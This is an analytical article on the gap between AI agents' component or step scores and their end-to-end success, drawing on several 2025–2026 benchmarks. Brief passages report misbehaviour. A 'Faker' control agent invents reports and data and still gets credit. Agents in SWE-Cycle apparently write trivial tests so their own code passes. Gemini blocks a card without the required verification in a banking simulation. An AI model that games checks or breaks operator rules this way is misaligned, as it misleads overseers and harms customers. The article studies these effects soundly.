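Repeating the tests would not have removed these problems. On one brain-scan task in *Imaging-101*, Opus 4.6 made the same convention error in 47 of 50 attempts.

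The choice of scaffold changed end-to-end success more than most differences between models did. The results above come from a simple scaffold that the researchers built. Claude Code, which could install software and inspect files freely, completed 32 of the 57 tasks, compared with 17 for Opus 4.6 in the simple scaffold. Claude Code has no plan or function scores, so its residual is unknown.

### Does compounding explain the gap on AstaBench?

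*AstaBench*, published in October 2025, reports the best-known gap between completing steps and completing whole research projects. On its harder set of 40 end-to-end tasks, the agent Asta Panda, running Claude Sonnet 4, completed 68% of the required steps on average but finished only one task. Asta CodeScientist, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 65% of the steps and also finished one task.

The rough calculation given earlier for this benchmark assumed about ten steps per task. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, a September 2026 report by the developers of a newer research system, allows a more exact calculation because it counts the required items in the same 40 tasks. Each task has between 8 and 17, with an average of 12.7. If each item independently had a 68% chance of success, an agent would complete every item in an average task about 0.8% of the time, which is 0.3 tasks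 out of 40. Asta Panda completed one. This calculation predicts an even wider gap between item scores and whole-task success than the one that alarmed readers, but the difference between 0.3 tasks and one is not statistically meaningful.

The newer system, Qiushi Engine, allows a better check because it completed more. Running a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it satisfied 416 of the 507 required items (82%) and finished four of the 40 tasks (10%). Multiplication predicts 8%, or 3.3 tasks. Accounting for the varying number of items per task raises the prediction to about 9%, since short tasks are disproportionately easy to complete. The observed rate is again slightly higher than predicted.

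The spread of the scores also supports this. The task scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, close to the roughly 11 expected if all 507 items had the same, independent chance of being met. Failures therefore did not cluster much in particular tasks, and nearly every task lost a few items. When failures are spread across tasks like this, a system that meets 82% of requirements will still leave most projects incomplete.

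Many of the missing items were work the system had not done. It did not provide repeated runs or the required statistical support in 16 tasks, omitted or did not properly document a required metric in 10, and lacked an ablation study, which removes one component at a time to see what each contributes, in 8. An agent that skips the third repetition of an experiment may well have combined everything else correctly.

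Grading errors probably also account for part of the gap. A judge that wrongly rejected 5% of correct items would fail about half of all perfect projects with 12 or 13 items. Wrongly accepting items raises the average score. *AstaBench* includes a control agent called Faker, which invents a report, code and data without doing any research. Using GPT-4.1, Faker received credit for 25% of the steps on the harder tasks but completed none of the tasks. Some of the 68% may therefore be credit for work that only looks finished.

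### Partial progress is not a component score

These calculations show that full completion is about as rare as the step averages imply. But earlier failures may already have lowered the step scores, so the calculations cannot establish whether the agents have an integration problem.

In one task, on extracting structured information from several documents, Qiushi Engine met 12 of 15 requirements. It didn't obtain the required dataset, and it also missed the statistical tests and the cross-validation, which checks results on different parts of the data. The report attributes the last two failures to the missing dataset. In a component test, the evaluator would supply the dataset at a checkpoint, and the agent might then pass both later steps. If it did, its score would rise from 12 to 14 of 15, although its ability had not changed.

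Component scores could therefore be higher than the step averages, and predictions based on them could show a shortfall that the step averages miss. For example, if Qiushi Engine passed 88% of the steps when started from correct checkpoints, it should complete about 20% of the tasks, and the observed 10% would be 10 points short. If it also passed 82% from checkpoints, there would be no shortfall. Nobody has published the checkpoint tests needed to tell which is the case.

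Partial-progress scores also depend on which steps a benchmark counts. An agent that writes a report, prepares the data and implements a baseline can get most of the points even if the project's central experiment fails. So a high step average alongside a low completion rate doesn't show that the agent nearly succeeded, or that it had all the parts and failed to put them together.

### An older gap, from 2025

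*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) reported an even starker contrast on 461 research tasks drawn from 51 published AI papers. For each task, the agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. Scores for individual aspects such as design or implementation reached 20% to 35%, but only 0.5% of the experiments were completely correct and ran successfully.

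The best agent by that measure was OpenHands, a coding scaffold, with OpenAI's o3-mini. It scored 18% for design, 20% for implementation and 21% for conclusions, and its code ran successfully 15% of the time. The product of these rates is 0.12%, or about half an experiment out of the 420 whose code Kon and colleagues checked by running it. The observed success rate was 0.5%, or about two experiments. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same scaffold had an expected rate of 0.25% and an observed rate of 0.4%, which is one experiment out of 235.

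Strictly speaking, these scores should not be multiplied together. The design and implementation scores are the average share of criteria that an agent met, but the calculation requires pass rates, meaning the share of attempts that met every criterion. A pass rate can't be higher than the average score, because a partly correct attempt raises the average but doesn't count as a pass. Using pass rates would therefore make the prediction even lower, and the agents would exceed it by more.

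Failures on two of the aspects, whether the code was appropriate and whether it could run, seem to have been largely unrelated. For o3-mini, the combined score for meeting both requirements was 2.9%, almost exactly the 3.0% expected from multiplying the two separate scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 14.9%, somewhat above the expected 11.6%. Neither agent did markedly worse at meeting both requirements together than its separate scores imply.

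Like the step averages on *AstaBench*, all of these scores come from single continuous attempts. A conclusion can be wrong because the experiment before it never ran, and Kon and colleagues did not test how well the agents draw conclusions from correct results. The agents were also too weak for such a test to reveal much about integration. At an expected success rate of 0.12%, an agent would complete about 0.5 experiments in 420 attempts on average. If integration problems halved that rate, it would complete about 0.25, and an evaluator would most likely see zero in both cases.

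## What is left of the gap when earlier work is corrected or answers are supplied?

To find the cause of a shortfall, an evaluator can replace one thing the agent inherited from earlier stages and see whether performance on the later stages recovers, as Horstmann and colleagues did with gold inputs in the fruit-fly study. If a correct dataset makes no difference, the evaluator can restore the agent's own dataset and clear its transcript instead, to check whether the long history caused the shortfall.

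Correcting earlier work usually raises scores on later stages even when there is no integration problem. Suppose a project has two stages, the agent passes each one 80% of the time from a correct start, and failing the first makes the second impossible. In full runs, the agent passes the second stage 64% of the time, and correct input raises this to 80%. The product baseline also predicts 64% for the whole project, so the residual is zero. The 16-point gain comes from removing the effect of first-stage failures, which the baseline already included. To find a residual, the evaluator has to compare success on whole projects with the baseline, or look at the later stage only in runs that passed the earlier one.

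### Fixing bugs one after another

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, make both kinds of comparison for software repair. They collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 open-source Python projects. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, which affect overlapping code. In the separate tests, the agent worked on each bug in a repository that already contained the developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In the continuous runs, it worked through the chain in a single repository, so it started each bug with the code its earlier fixes had left. The agent began a new conversation for each bug and continued even if it had failed to fix the previous one.

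Seven models, each in three versions of the same scaffold, fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when they started from the correct repository and 36.5% when they started from code containing their own earlier fixes. All 21 combinations did worse on their own code. When the earlier fixes were correct, most models fixed the later bugs more often than the first, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. When the models built on their own fixes, however, success fell steeply over the sequence of bugs. In the version of the scaffold that summarised long transcripts, the models fixed the third bug 68.4% of the time from correct code and 20.6% of the time from their own.

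The residual has to come from the results for whole chains, because these figures only compare starting states. The expected success rate is 20.0%, the share of chains in which the agents fixed every bug in the separate tests. In the continuous runs, they fixed every bug in 17.0% of the chains, so the residual is only 3 points, or 0.16 in log units. It is fairly consistent, since 17 of the 21 combinations completed fewer chains in the continuous runs, two completed more and two completed the same number. However, all the combinations attempted the same chains, so their results aren't fully independent.

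The drop per bug can be so much larger because almost all of it happened in chains that the agent had already failed. In the summarising version, the agents completed 22.0% of the chains in the separate tests and 18.7% in the continuous runs. Only about 3 of the 48 points lost on the third bug therefore came from completed chains, and the other 45 came from chains in which the agent had failed an earlier bug. In the continuous runs, an agent that had failed one of the first two bugs almost never fixed the third. That is a good reason for concern if a maintainer wants as many bugs fixed as possible, but the separate tests still predicted nearly correctly how often an agent would complete a whole chain.

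Jin and colleagues also found that, among the agents that kept their full transcript, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs (48%) were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from the correct repository. They call these chain errors and attribute them to the agent's accumulated changes, but some probably occur by chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of fixing a bug from either starting state, half of its failures in the continuous run would count as chain errors, even though its earlier work had made no difference.

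When the researchers could trace a chain error to a particular file, the agent had changed too little earlier on about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files, while the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because it relied on the other changes. It is debatable whether this is poor integration. A careful engineer might have seen the need for the extra changes, but the report didn't mention them, and the researchers accept that some later requirements were impossible to infer. The correct repository already includes this unrequested work, which may explain part of the 3-point residual.

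Changing the agent's memory had less effect than changing the code. When agents kept their conversation from one bug to the next, they fixed 36.9% of the bugs, compared with 36.5% when they did not. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. Agents that kept the full transcript of their work on a bug lost a third of their success when they moved from correct code to their own. Agents that tried to shorten the context, by summarising the transcript or passing the editing to a second model, lost about 40%.

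The size of the drop may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the researchers kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of its bugs from correct code, which favours bugs that are manageable from that starting point. Second, the paper's figures conflict. Its breakdown by source dataset implies average success rates of about 57% from correct code and 49% from the agent's own code, a drop of 8 points rather than 22. Both sets of figures are supposed to average over all models and scaffold versions, so they can't both be right.

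### A codebase that keeps growing

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) extends the test to longer software development. A planner releases each milestone once the milestones it depends on are complete. The agent builds all of them in one codebase, so early shortcuts and hidden bugs can make later milestones harder. After each submission, the evaluators copy the code into a separate container and test it there.

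As mentioned earlier, agents scored roughly 80% or higher on separate milestones but at most 38% in continuous work. This also compares states, and compounding failures may explain some or all of the gap. If an agent passes each milestone 80% of the time and any failure ruins everything that depends on it, four dependent milestones will all succeed 41% of the time, and the figure for five is 33%. A score of 38% could arise without any integration problem if a typical milestone depended on three or four others. If most milestones depended on only one other, 38% would be far lower than compounding alone would produce.

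### Three phases of one repair

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, divided the repair of a software issue into setting up the environment, writing the fix and writing tests for it. Six models attempted each phase separately on 489 issues, with correct versions of the other phases supplied where needed. They then did all three phases in one session, starting from a bare repository. An AI judge read and ran the code, and an agent solved an issue only if it got full marks for every phase. The published solve rates are enough to calculate a product baseline:

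| Model | Expected success | Observed success | Residual in points | Log residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.1% | 12.3% | 9 | 0.54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.7% | 13.5% | 3 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 9 | 1.63 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 8.8% | 6.8% | 2 | 0.27 |

All six models did at least slightly worse than predicted, whereas every model in the scientific imaging tasks did better. The issues come from three older benchmarks of different difficulty, but averaging over easy and hard issues doesn't explain the shortfall, because multiplying within each benchmark before averaging raises the prediction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 21% to 24% and so makes its shortfall larger.

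Differences in grading are a more serious problem. When an agent wrote the fix separately, it got no marks for the part of the grade based on running the code if any of the tests for the bug failed. In the full session, passing some of the tests earned half marks and passing almost all of them earned full marks. The environment also had to pass the project's tests in the separate phase but only had to load them in the full session. This more lenient grading of the full session would hide part of a shortfall. But the judge applied a stricter standard when reading code from the full session, expecting minimal changes and close agreement with the developers' solution, which would create or enlarge a shortfall. For most models, the residuals are small enough that stricter or looser grading could change their sign.

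Guan and colleagues conclude that working on all the phases in one session improved the early phases and worsened test writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for running the fix rose from 57 to 90 out of 100, though easier grading must account for some of that. The decline in test writing is more convincing because its grading criteria hardly changed. The judge's score for test quality fell for all six models, by 8 to 26 points. Guan and colleagues attribute this to agents writing trivial tests to get their own code through and finish quickly. Another likely cause is that the separate phase gave the agent a correctly repaired program, which shows what the tests should check, while in the full session the agent had only its own fix.

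The researchers also removed one phase at a time from the full session, and scores for the remaining phases dropped. Removing test writing particularly lowered the scores for the environment and the fix, apparently because agents used the tests to find and repair faults in their earlier work. The residual therefore reflects both the benefit and the harm of doing the phases together, and both may be substantial for a model whose residual is near zero.

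Kimi K2.5's large log residual may reflect something narrower than poor integration, such as a single recurring fault. In the full session, it solved 10% of the issues from a multilingual benchmark but only 0.4% of the 225 issues from SWE-bench Verified, where most of the other models did best.

### The compositionality gap

Before agents became common, Ofir Press and colleagues studied a similar failure in language models and named it the compositionality gap. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3 models on factual questions with two steps. For example, a model may correctly answer who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and when John Boyne was born (1971), but get the answer wrong when asked for the birth year of the book's author. The gap is the share of two-step questions that the model gets wrong, out of those for which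 it answers both parts correctly. Expected success is in effect 100%, because the calculation leaves out every question where the model fails a part.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini et al., 2024) found a related gap in pairs of chained grade-school maths problems. The product baseline applies again, so a model that solves each problem 90% of the time falls short only if it solves fewer than 81% of the pairs.

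*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) looked for the gap in newer models. Its tasks each require two steps and cover facts, translation, arithmetic and word puzzles. A wide range of models were compared on four of these tasks. For Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% in the smallest to 39% in the largest, but it did not shrink between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models trained to reason at length before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, from the same generation. It was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, compared with 41% for its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

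The models without this training had to answer immediately, without writing down the intermediate result. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of doing two steps at once. A research agent saves its cleaned dataset to a file and reads it back later, so it doesn't have quite the same problem.

The study also raises doubt about whether component scores can predict end-to-end success at all. One small Llama 3 model did not combine the parts correctly more often on the tasks where it more often knew both. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the model's internal representations for signs of the intermediate answer. They found such signs on some tasks, but on others the model seemed to go straight from the question to the final answer, and it could be right either way. A model that goes straight to the final answer doesn't need the parts that the evaluator tested. Højmark and colleagues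 had the same difficulty with their fixed list of milestones.

### Supplying the plan and the answers

If a model fails because it can't find or solve the intermediate steps, it should succeed once someone supplies them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a method called OracleLadder. GPT-5.4 Thinking divided each of 354 maths problems into milestones with known answers, usually about two per problem. Six other models tried each milestone on its own. They also tried the whole problem with no help, with a roadmap listing the milestones, and with the roadmap plus all the milestone answers. Models had eight attempts at each test and passed if at least one answer was correct. A program checked the answers.

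The researchers sorted the failures using both sets of tests. When a model can solve every milestone alone but fails the whole problem, the failure is a roadmap gap if the list of milestones is enough to fix it, an execution gap if the model also needs the answers, and a composition gap if the model fails even with all the answers. The composition gap is stricter than the compositionality gap, where the model has to produce the intermediate answer itself. When a model can't solve every milestone, the failure is a missing-milestone gap if help is enough to solve the problem and a capability gap if it isn't.

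The benefit depended on the content of the help, not just on the extra text. One model, trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards for solving milestones, solved 96 of the 354 problems without help, 123 with the correct roadmap, and 140 with the roadmap and the milestone answers. It still solved 96 with general advice about breaking a problem into steps, and only 78 with a roadmap for a different problem. With the correct roadmap but wrong milestone answers it solved 119, so knowing which steps to take accounted for more than half of the benefit.

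Yet many problems remained unsolved at every level of help:

| Model | Solved without help | Solved only with help | Composition gap | Composition gap after grading review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21% | 21% | 48% | 37% |
| The same model, trained on final answers | 30% | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| The same model, also trained on milestones | 27% | 19% | 47% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 15% | 33% | 24% |
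| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 21% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40% | 11% | 35% | 25% |

The most common kind of failure for every model was the composition gap, where the model could solve every milestone but failed the full problem without help. gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the smallest gaps, but mainly because they solved more problems without help. When given the roadmap and answers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B-Base still failed 72% of the problems in their gaps, and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed 80%. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 moves from second place to last, and gpt-oss-20b does no better than Qwen3-8B-Base, a much weaker model.

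Wang and colleagues checked how much their ranking depended on the choice of problems. They took each model in turn, kept only the problems it had failed without help despite solving all the milestones, and ranked the other five models by how many composition gaps they had. The rankings agreed well, with an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.80, where 1 means identical order. With a smaller token budget for the milestone tests, the average was 0.62. However, any two rankings had only four models in common, and all the problems came from the same set of 354. The check shows that the order is fairly stable within this set, but not that it would hold on other problems.

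### How many of the failures are real?

The last column of the table excludes problems that GPT-5.5 flagged as probable grading errors. In some, the reference answer was garbled, and in others the checking program couldn't read a correct answer in an unusual form. GPT-5.5 flagged 22% to 29% of each model's composition gaps. The corrected range of 24% to 37% is a rough estimate because these flags weren't very reliable. On 74 problems that two of the researchers had also examined, GPT-5.5 agreed with them 51 times about whether the grading was at fault, and it flagged only 6 of the 20 problems they considered faulty.

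The remaining gap also includes problems with an incomplete roadmap. The two researchers examined 100 problems that the milestone-trained model had failed at every level of help. They judged that half of the roadmaps lacked a necessary step, so even someone given all the milestone answers would still have had to work out that step. Another 26 problems had faulty reference answers or grading, five were beyond the model's ability, and one had an unclear milestone. That left 18 genuine composition failures. When the same model tried those 18 problems again, it solved 11, six of them without any help.

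If these 100 problems are typical of the 189 that the model never solved, genuine composition failures would be about 10% of the full set, compared with 47% in the original category. Failures that recurred on the second try would be about 4%. These estimates could be too low, because the researchers labelled a problem a composition failure only when both of them agreed. They also repaired many of the incomplete roadmaps and faulty answers, but some of those problems remained unsolved. Counting these as possible composition failures would raise the total to 57 of the 100.

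The researchers then retested the 18 supposed composition failures. The milestone-trained model was no longer available, so they used gpt-oss-20b and a different 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off. They gave both models the roadmap and every milestone answer, and graded eight attempts per problem by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 problems at least once, and solved 14 of those in at least six of the eight attempts. gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective reference answers.

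One of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved came with wrong milestone answers, which the model followed. gpt-oss-20b identified the contradiction in several attempts and reached the correct result in seven of eight. The other problem is the one clear failure, because Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight separate attempts but still got the whole problem wrong all eight times when given both correct answers. It gave the area as 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. gpt-oss-20b solved this problem in six of eight attempts with the same help. On a third problem, Qwen3-8B again solved every milestone each time but the whole problem only once.

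A model can therefore have all the intermediate answers and still be unable to finish. The retest can't show how often this happened to the original model, because a different model's success on a problem doesn't prove that the original failure was a grading error. It is also uncertain how much the clear case has to do with integration. The teacher's roadmaps end with a step that turns the milestone answers into the final answer. The researchers didn't show the models this step or test it separately, because that would have given away the final answer. The step has its own mathematical difficulty, so a model that fails it may be poor at combining results, or it may lack the particular idea the step requires, just as an agent can fail a stage that the evaluator forgot to test.

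### Problems chosen for their gap

The high share of composition gaps partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They began with 2,000, and the teacher produced usable roadmaps for 1,024. They then kept the problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in all eight attempts despite solving every milestone at least once. Requiring at least two milestones left 354. Every problem in the set had therefore already shown a gap for one model. Some of those gaps were temporary. Qwen3-8B-Base later solved 76 of the problems without help when it tried again with a larger token budget.

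This method also tends to collect faulty problems. If a problem has a wrong reference answer but correct milestone answers, a capable model will pass all the milestones and fail the whole problem every time, which is the pattern the researchers selected for. Other models would fail it too, so finding the same gap in models not used for the selection doesn't rule out faulty problems as the cause. A roadmap that lacks a difficult step has the same effect.

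When the researchers selected problems without requiring a model to pass the milestones, composition gaps almost disappeared. Qwen3-8B had none on 35 MATH500 problems and one on 38 AIME problems. But the new roadmaps had about five milestones per problem, and the model solved only 29% of the MATH500 milestones and 38% of the AIME milestones alone. A composition gap requires the model to solve all of a problem's milestones, so hardly any problem could have one. On ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help, 41% with a plan and 89% with correct helper functions. With the functions supplied, the model solved all ten at least once, so there were no composition gaps there either.

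The number of composition gaps can also change when a different teacher writes the roadmaps. With the original roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b showed a composition gap on 12 of 39 problems. None of the 12 kept that label when it was retested with new roadmaps written by another model, Inkling. Inkling divided each problem into about seven milestones, and gpt-oss-20b rarely solved all of them. When the label required solving only half of the milestones, seven of the 12 kept it. The effect of the help was more stable. In a related comparison on 53 problems, the result with a roadmap stayed the same for 83% of the problems after the teacher changed, and the result with a roadmap and answers stayed the same for 87%.

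## Does the residual stay the same across tasks and models?

If integration ability is a property of the model, a model that falls far short of its predicted end-to-end success on one set of projects should also fall far short on others. Evaluators can check this by comparing residuals across two halves of one task set, different task families, different scaffolds, or different reasonable ways of dividing the same project into stages. So far, only the comparison between halves has given an encouraging result. The residual can even change sign between task families, there is little evidence on scaffolds, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of different ways of dividing one project.

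A good result on one check is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, an agent that misunderstands a bank's rules for blocking stolen cards will do so in both halves of a banking benchmark, so its shortfall will look stable even if it has no such trouble when cleaning data or repairing software.

### Two halves of a banking benchmark

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 model services from eight families, one per developer. Each service handled 96 or 97 dialogues with a simulated bank customer and had to use the bank's tools and follow its rules on identity checks and confirmations.

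The researchers scored each service on seven capabilities, mostly using public benchmarks: understanding a task, finding relevant information, using knowledge, combining information from long texts, reasoning, following format instructions, and judging whether its own answers are correct. A language model then scored seven operations in the banking dialogues: interpreting the goal, keeping track of the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors, and knowing when to stop. The average of these seven operation scores is the overall operation score, out of 100.

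Guo and colleagues predicted that score from the capability scores using ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero so that a small sample doesn't produce extreme ones. They left out one model family at a time, so the prediction for a Claude model came from an equation fitted without any Claude models. The table below shows ten of the 15 services. Guo and colleagues subtract predicted from observed scores, but the table reverses the signs so that a shortfall is positive.

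| Model | Predicted score | Observed score | Residual in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 65.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.3 | 65.8 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.3 | 66.7 | −3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.2 | 69.7 | −5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3 | 68.9 | −6.6 |
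| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | −8.0 |

All three Claude models did better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by far the furthest below its prediction. But the other Gemini model did about as well as predicted, and one DeepSeek model did better than predicted while the other did worse. The three Claude results also aren't independent, because their predictions came from the same equation and would share any error in it.

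To test whether the residuals repeat, the researchers split the 93 tasks that every service had attempted into groups of 37 and 56, keeping related scenarios together, and recalculated everything in each group. The two rankings of the services had a correlation of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.84. Over 20 other splits, the median correlation was 0.76 and the range was 0.55 to 0.86.

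The residuals for single operations were less consistent. The correlation was 0.80 for monitoring progress but 0.01 for recovering from errors, with a median of 0.20 over the other splits. The largest residuals in the study were also for recovery, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 20 points above their predictions. These large residuals are therefore among the least likely to recur.

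### What repeated between the halves

The stable ranking may have little to do with the predictions. In the published figures, the order of the 15 services by residual is almost exactly the reverse of their order by observed score (a correlation of −0.94). Services that did well on one half of the banking tasks tended to do well on the other half too, and this alone would make the residuals similar across the two halves.

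The predictions were also weak. They missed the observed score by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for an equation that ignores the capability scores and predicts the average of the other families. Their predictive skill was 0.37, where 0 is no better than that average and 1 is perfect. But the predicted ranking correlated only 0.17 with the observed one.

Even this modest predictive skill depends on how strongly the regression shrinks its coefficients. Guo and colleagues chose the strength after trying several values on the full group of models. When they instead chose it using only the families in each training set, the average error rose to 8.0 points, higher than the error from ignoring the capability scores. Eight families are too few to fit an equation with seven predictors much more reliably.

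Both halves also used the same capability scores, and errors in those scores can make a residual repeat. Bias in the scoring of the dialogues can do the same, and no human independently checked that scoring. If the language model that scored them gave higher scores to the way Claude models write, for instance, the Claude models would score above their predictions in both halves.

A further experiment suggests that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall is real but isn't a problem of integration. Guo and colleagues restored saved dialogues and let three models continue from the same point several times. In one dialogue, the customer's card had been stolen, and Gemini permanently blocked it without the required verification in all three repetitions. It still did so when they added a reminder to check the rules. Across the 18 tasks, Gemini repeatedly broke the rules in four, GLM-5.2 in two and Claude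 Fable 5 in one.

These models started from a prepared history rather than their own earlier work, so the experiment resembles a component test. If the capability scores had included a test of following a bank's rules, Gemini's predicted score would probably have been lower and its residual smaller. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of the stages an agent must complete, because any skill they leave out ends up in the residual.

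Adding the operation scores to the capability scores also reduced the average error in predicting how well each service did on the banking tasks overall, from 6.9 to 4.6 points. But the operation scores came from the same dialogues as the results they predicted, so one wrong action could lower both. The smaller error therefore doesn't show that the residual can predict success on new tasks, and all the tasks tested were about banking.

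The OracleLadder rankings of models by composition gap were similarly consistent, but again only within one set of problems.

### Different families of task

The residual looks less stable when earlier studies are compared. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were both tested on the scientific imaging tasks and the three-phase software repairs. GPT-5.4 scored 8 points above the product of its component scores on imaging and 1 point below it on software repair. Kimi K2.5 scored 6 points above on imaging and 9 points below on software repair. The kind of task may not be the cause, because the studies also used different scaffolds and grading rules, but an evaluator could not apply either model's residual from one study to the other.

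*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five models in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics, research and manufacturing. Its 1,050 tasks come in five sizes, measured by the number of tokens a reference program exchanges with the tools while solving the task. The smallest tasks take up to about 64,000 tokens and the largest up to a million. An agent succeeds at a task only if it meets all of the task's many local goals, such as completing a booking or production order, and some overall requirements.

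Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, the share that completed the whole task fell from 92.1% at the smallest size to 65.7% at the largest. Nearly all the unsuccessful runs still had unfinished parts, so this drop doesn't show that putting finished parts together became harder. Only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal and still failed.

Larger tasks have more goals to miss. Scores on local goals are also step scores from full runs, not component scores, and some of these goals already require the parts to fit together. For example, a package of financial data counts only once the agent has included it correctly in the accounts for that stage. Some integration failures may therefore appear as missed local goals.

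The fall also combines very different models:

| Model | Local goals met, smallest tasks | Tasks completed, smallest | Local goals met, largest tasks | Tasks completed, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94% | 83% | 49% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89% | 75% | 56% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 79% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 51% | 34% | 2% |

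About 860 runs met 80% of their goals at the smallest size, but only about 356 did at the largest. Grok 4.6 accounted for a quarter of the completed tasks at the smallest size and nearly half at the largest. The overall fall would probably have been steeper without Grok.

The published averages also limit what each model's own figures could be. Among runs that met 80% of their goals, Grok must have completed at least 93% of the smallest tasks and at least 67% of the largest, so its completion rate fell by at most 33 points and possibly by much less. GPT-5.6 Sol must have completed at least 58% of the smallest tasks and at most 31% of the largest, a fall of at least 27 points.

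The ranking of the models also depended on the kind of work. Grok completed 95% of the logistics tasks, while no other model completed more than 43%. But on finance tasks that involved matching payments to invoices, Grok completed only 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 28%. GPT-5.6 Sol also met 97% of the local goals in those tasks, about twice Grok's share.

### How many families of task are enough?

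Statisticians describe such patterns with variance components, which divide the variation in a score according to its sources. Suppose an evaluator measures the residuals of many models in percentage points. Lasting differences between models contribute a variance of 4. Differences in how well each model suits a particular family of task contribute 12, and noise between runs contributes 8. Generalisability is the share of the total that comes from the lasting differences. For residuals from one family of task, it is

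4 ÷ (4 + 12 + 8) = 0.17

If the evaluator tests eight families with the same number of runs in each and averages the results, the last two components shrink to an eighth:

4 ÷ (4 + 12/8 + 8/8) = 0.62

Unlimited runs of a single family would remove the noise but not the variance component of 12, so generalisability could not exceed 0.25. Reaching 0.8 would take 20 families.

With these numbers, residuals from two sets of tasks in the same family would have a correlation of 0.67, because the lasting differences and the effects of that family would both recur. The correlation with residuals from a different family would be only 0.17. The consistency that Guo and colleagues found within banking is therefore compatible with very little consistency elsewhere.

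Liu and colleagues' results for the largest tasks allow a rough estimate of generalisability from real data. For the share of tasks completed, it is about 0.4 from one business setting and 0.8 from all seven. For the gap between local goals met and tasks completed, it is only about 0.1 and 0.4. This gap isn't an integration residual, and it is necessarily small for a model that meets few goals. The estimates are also very uncertain because they come from only five models. Still, they fit the pattern expected of difference scores, in which the gap between two scores is less consistent than the scores themselves.

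### Different scaffolds

GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in the table above are due in large part to its scaffold. When Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks in OpenAI's Codex, with the same limits on tool use, the model completed 84% of them, compared with 18% in the original setup. In the original setup, it often stopped early. In one documentation task, it stopped after 11 of 81 pages with 90% of its permitted tool calls left. On the finance tasks, the number of failed final answers fell from 38 to eight in Codex, so an evaluator who saw only the original results might have mistaken the early stopping for a basic weakness in long projects.

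The two setups differed in the tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of long histories, so it is unclear which mattered. Liu and colleagues didn't run the other four models in Codex. If all five had improved by a similar amount, their order might have stayed the same.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, found that models do tend to keep their order. They analysed public results from coding benchmarks with a method from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. They split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold:

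log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The equation has no term for a model that suits one scaffold especially well, so a good scaffold in the equation raises every model's log-odds by the same amount.

The researchers tested the equation on combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the data used to fit it, although each model and each scaffold appeared there in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the equation gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. The figure was 95% for an equation fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted, and 85% for predictions based only on each task's average success rate.

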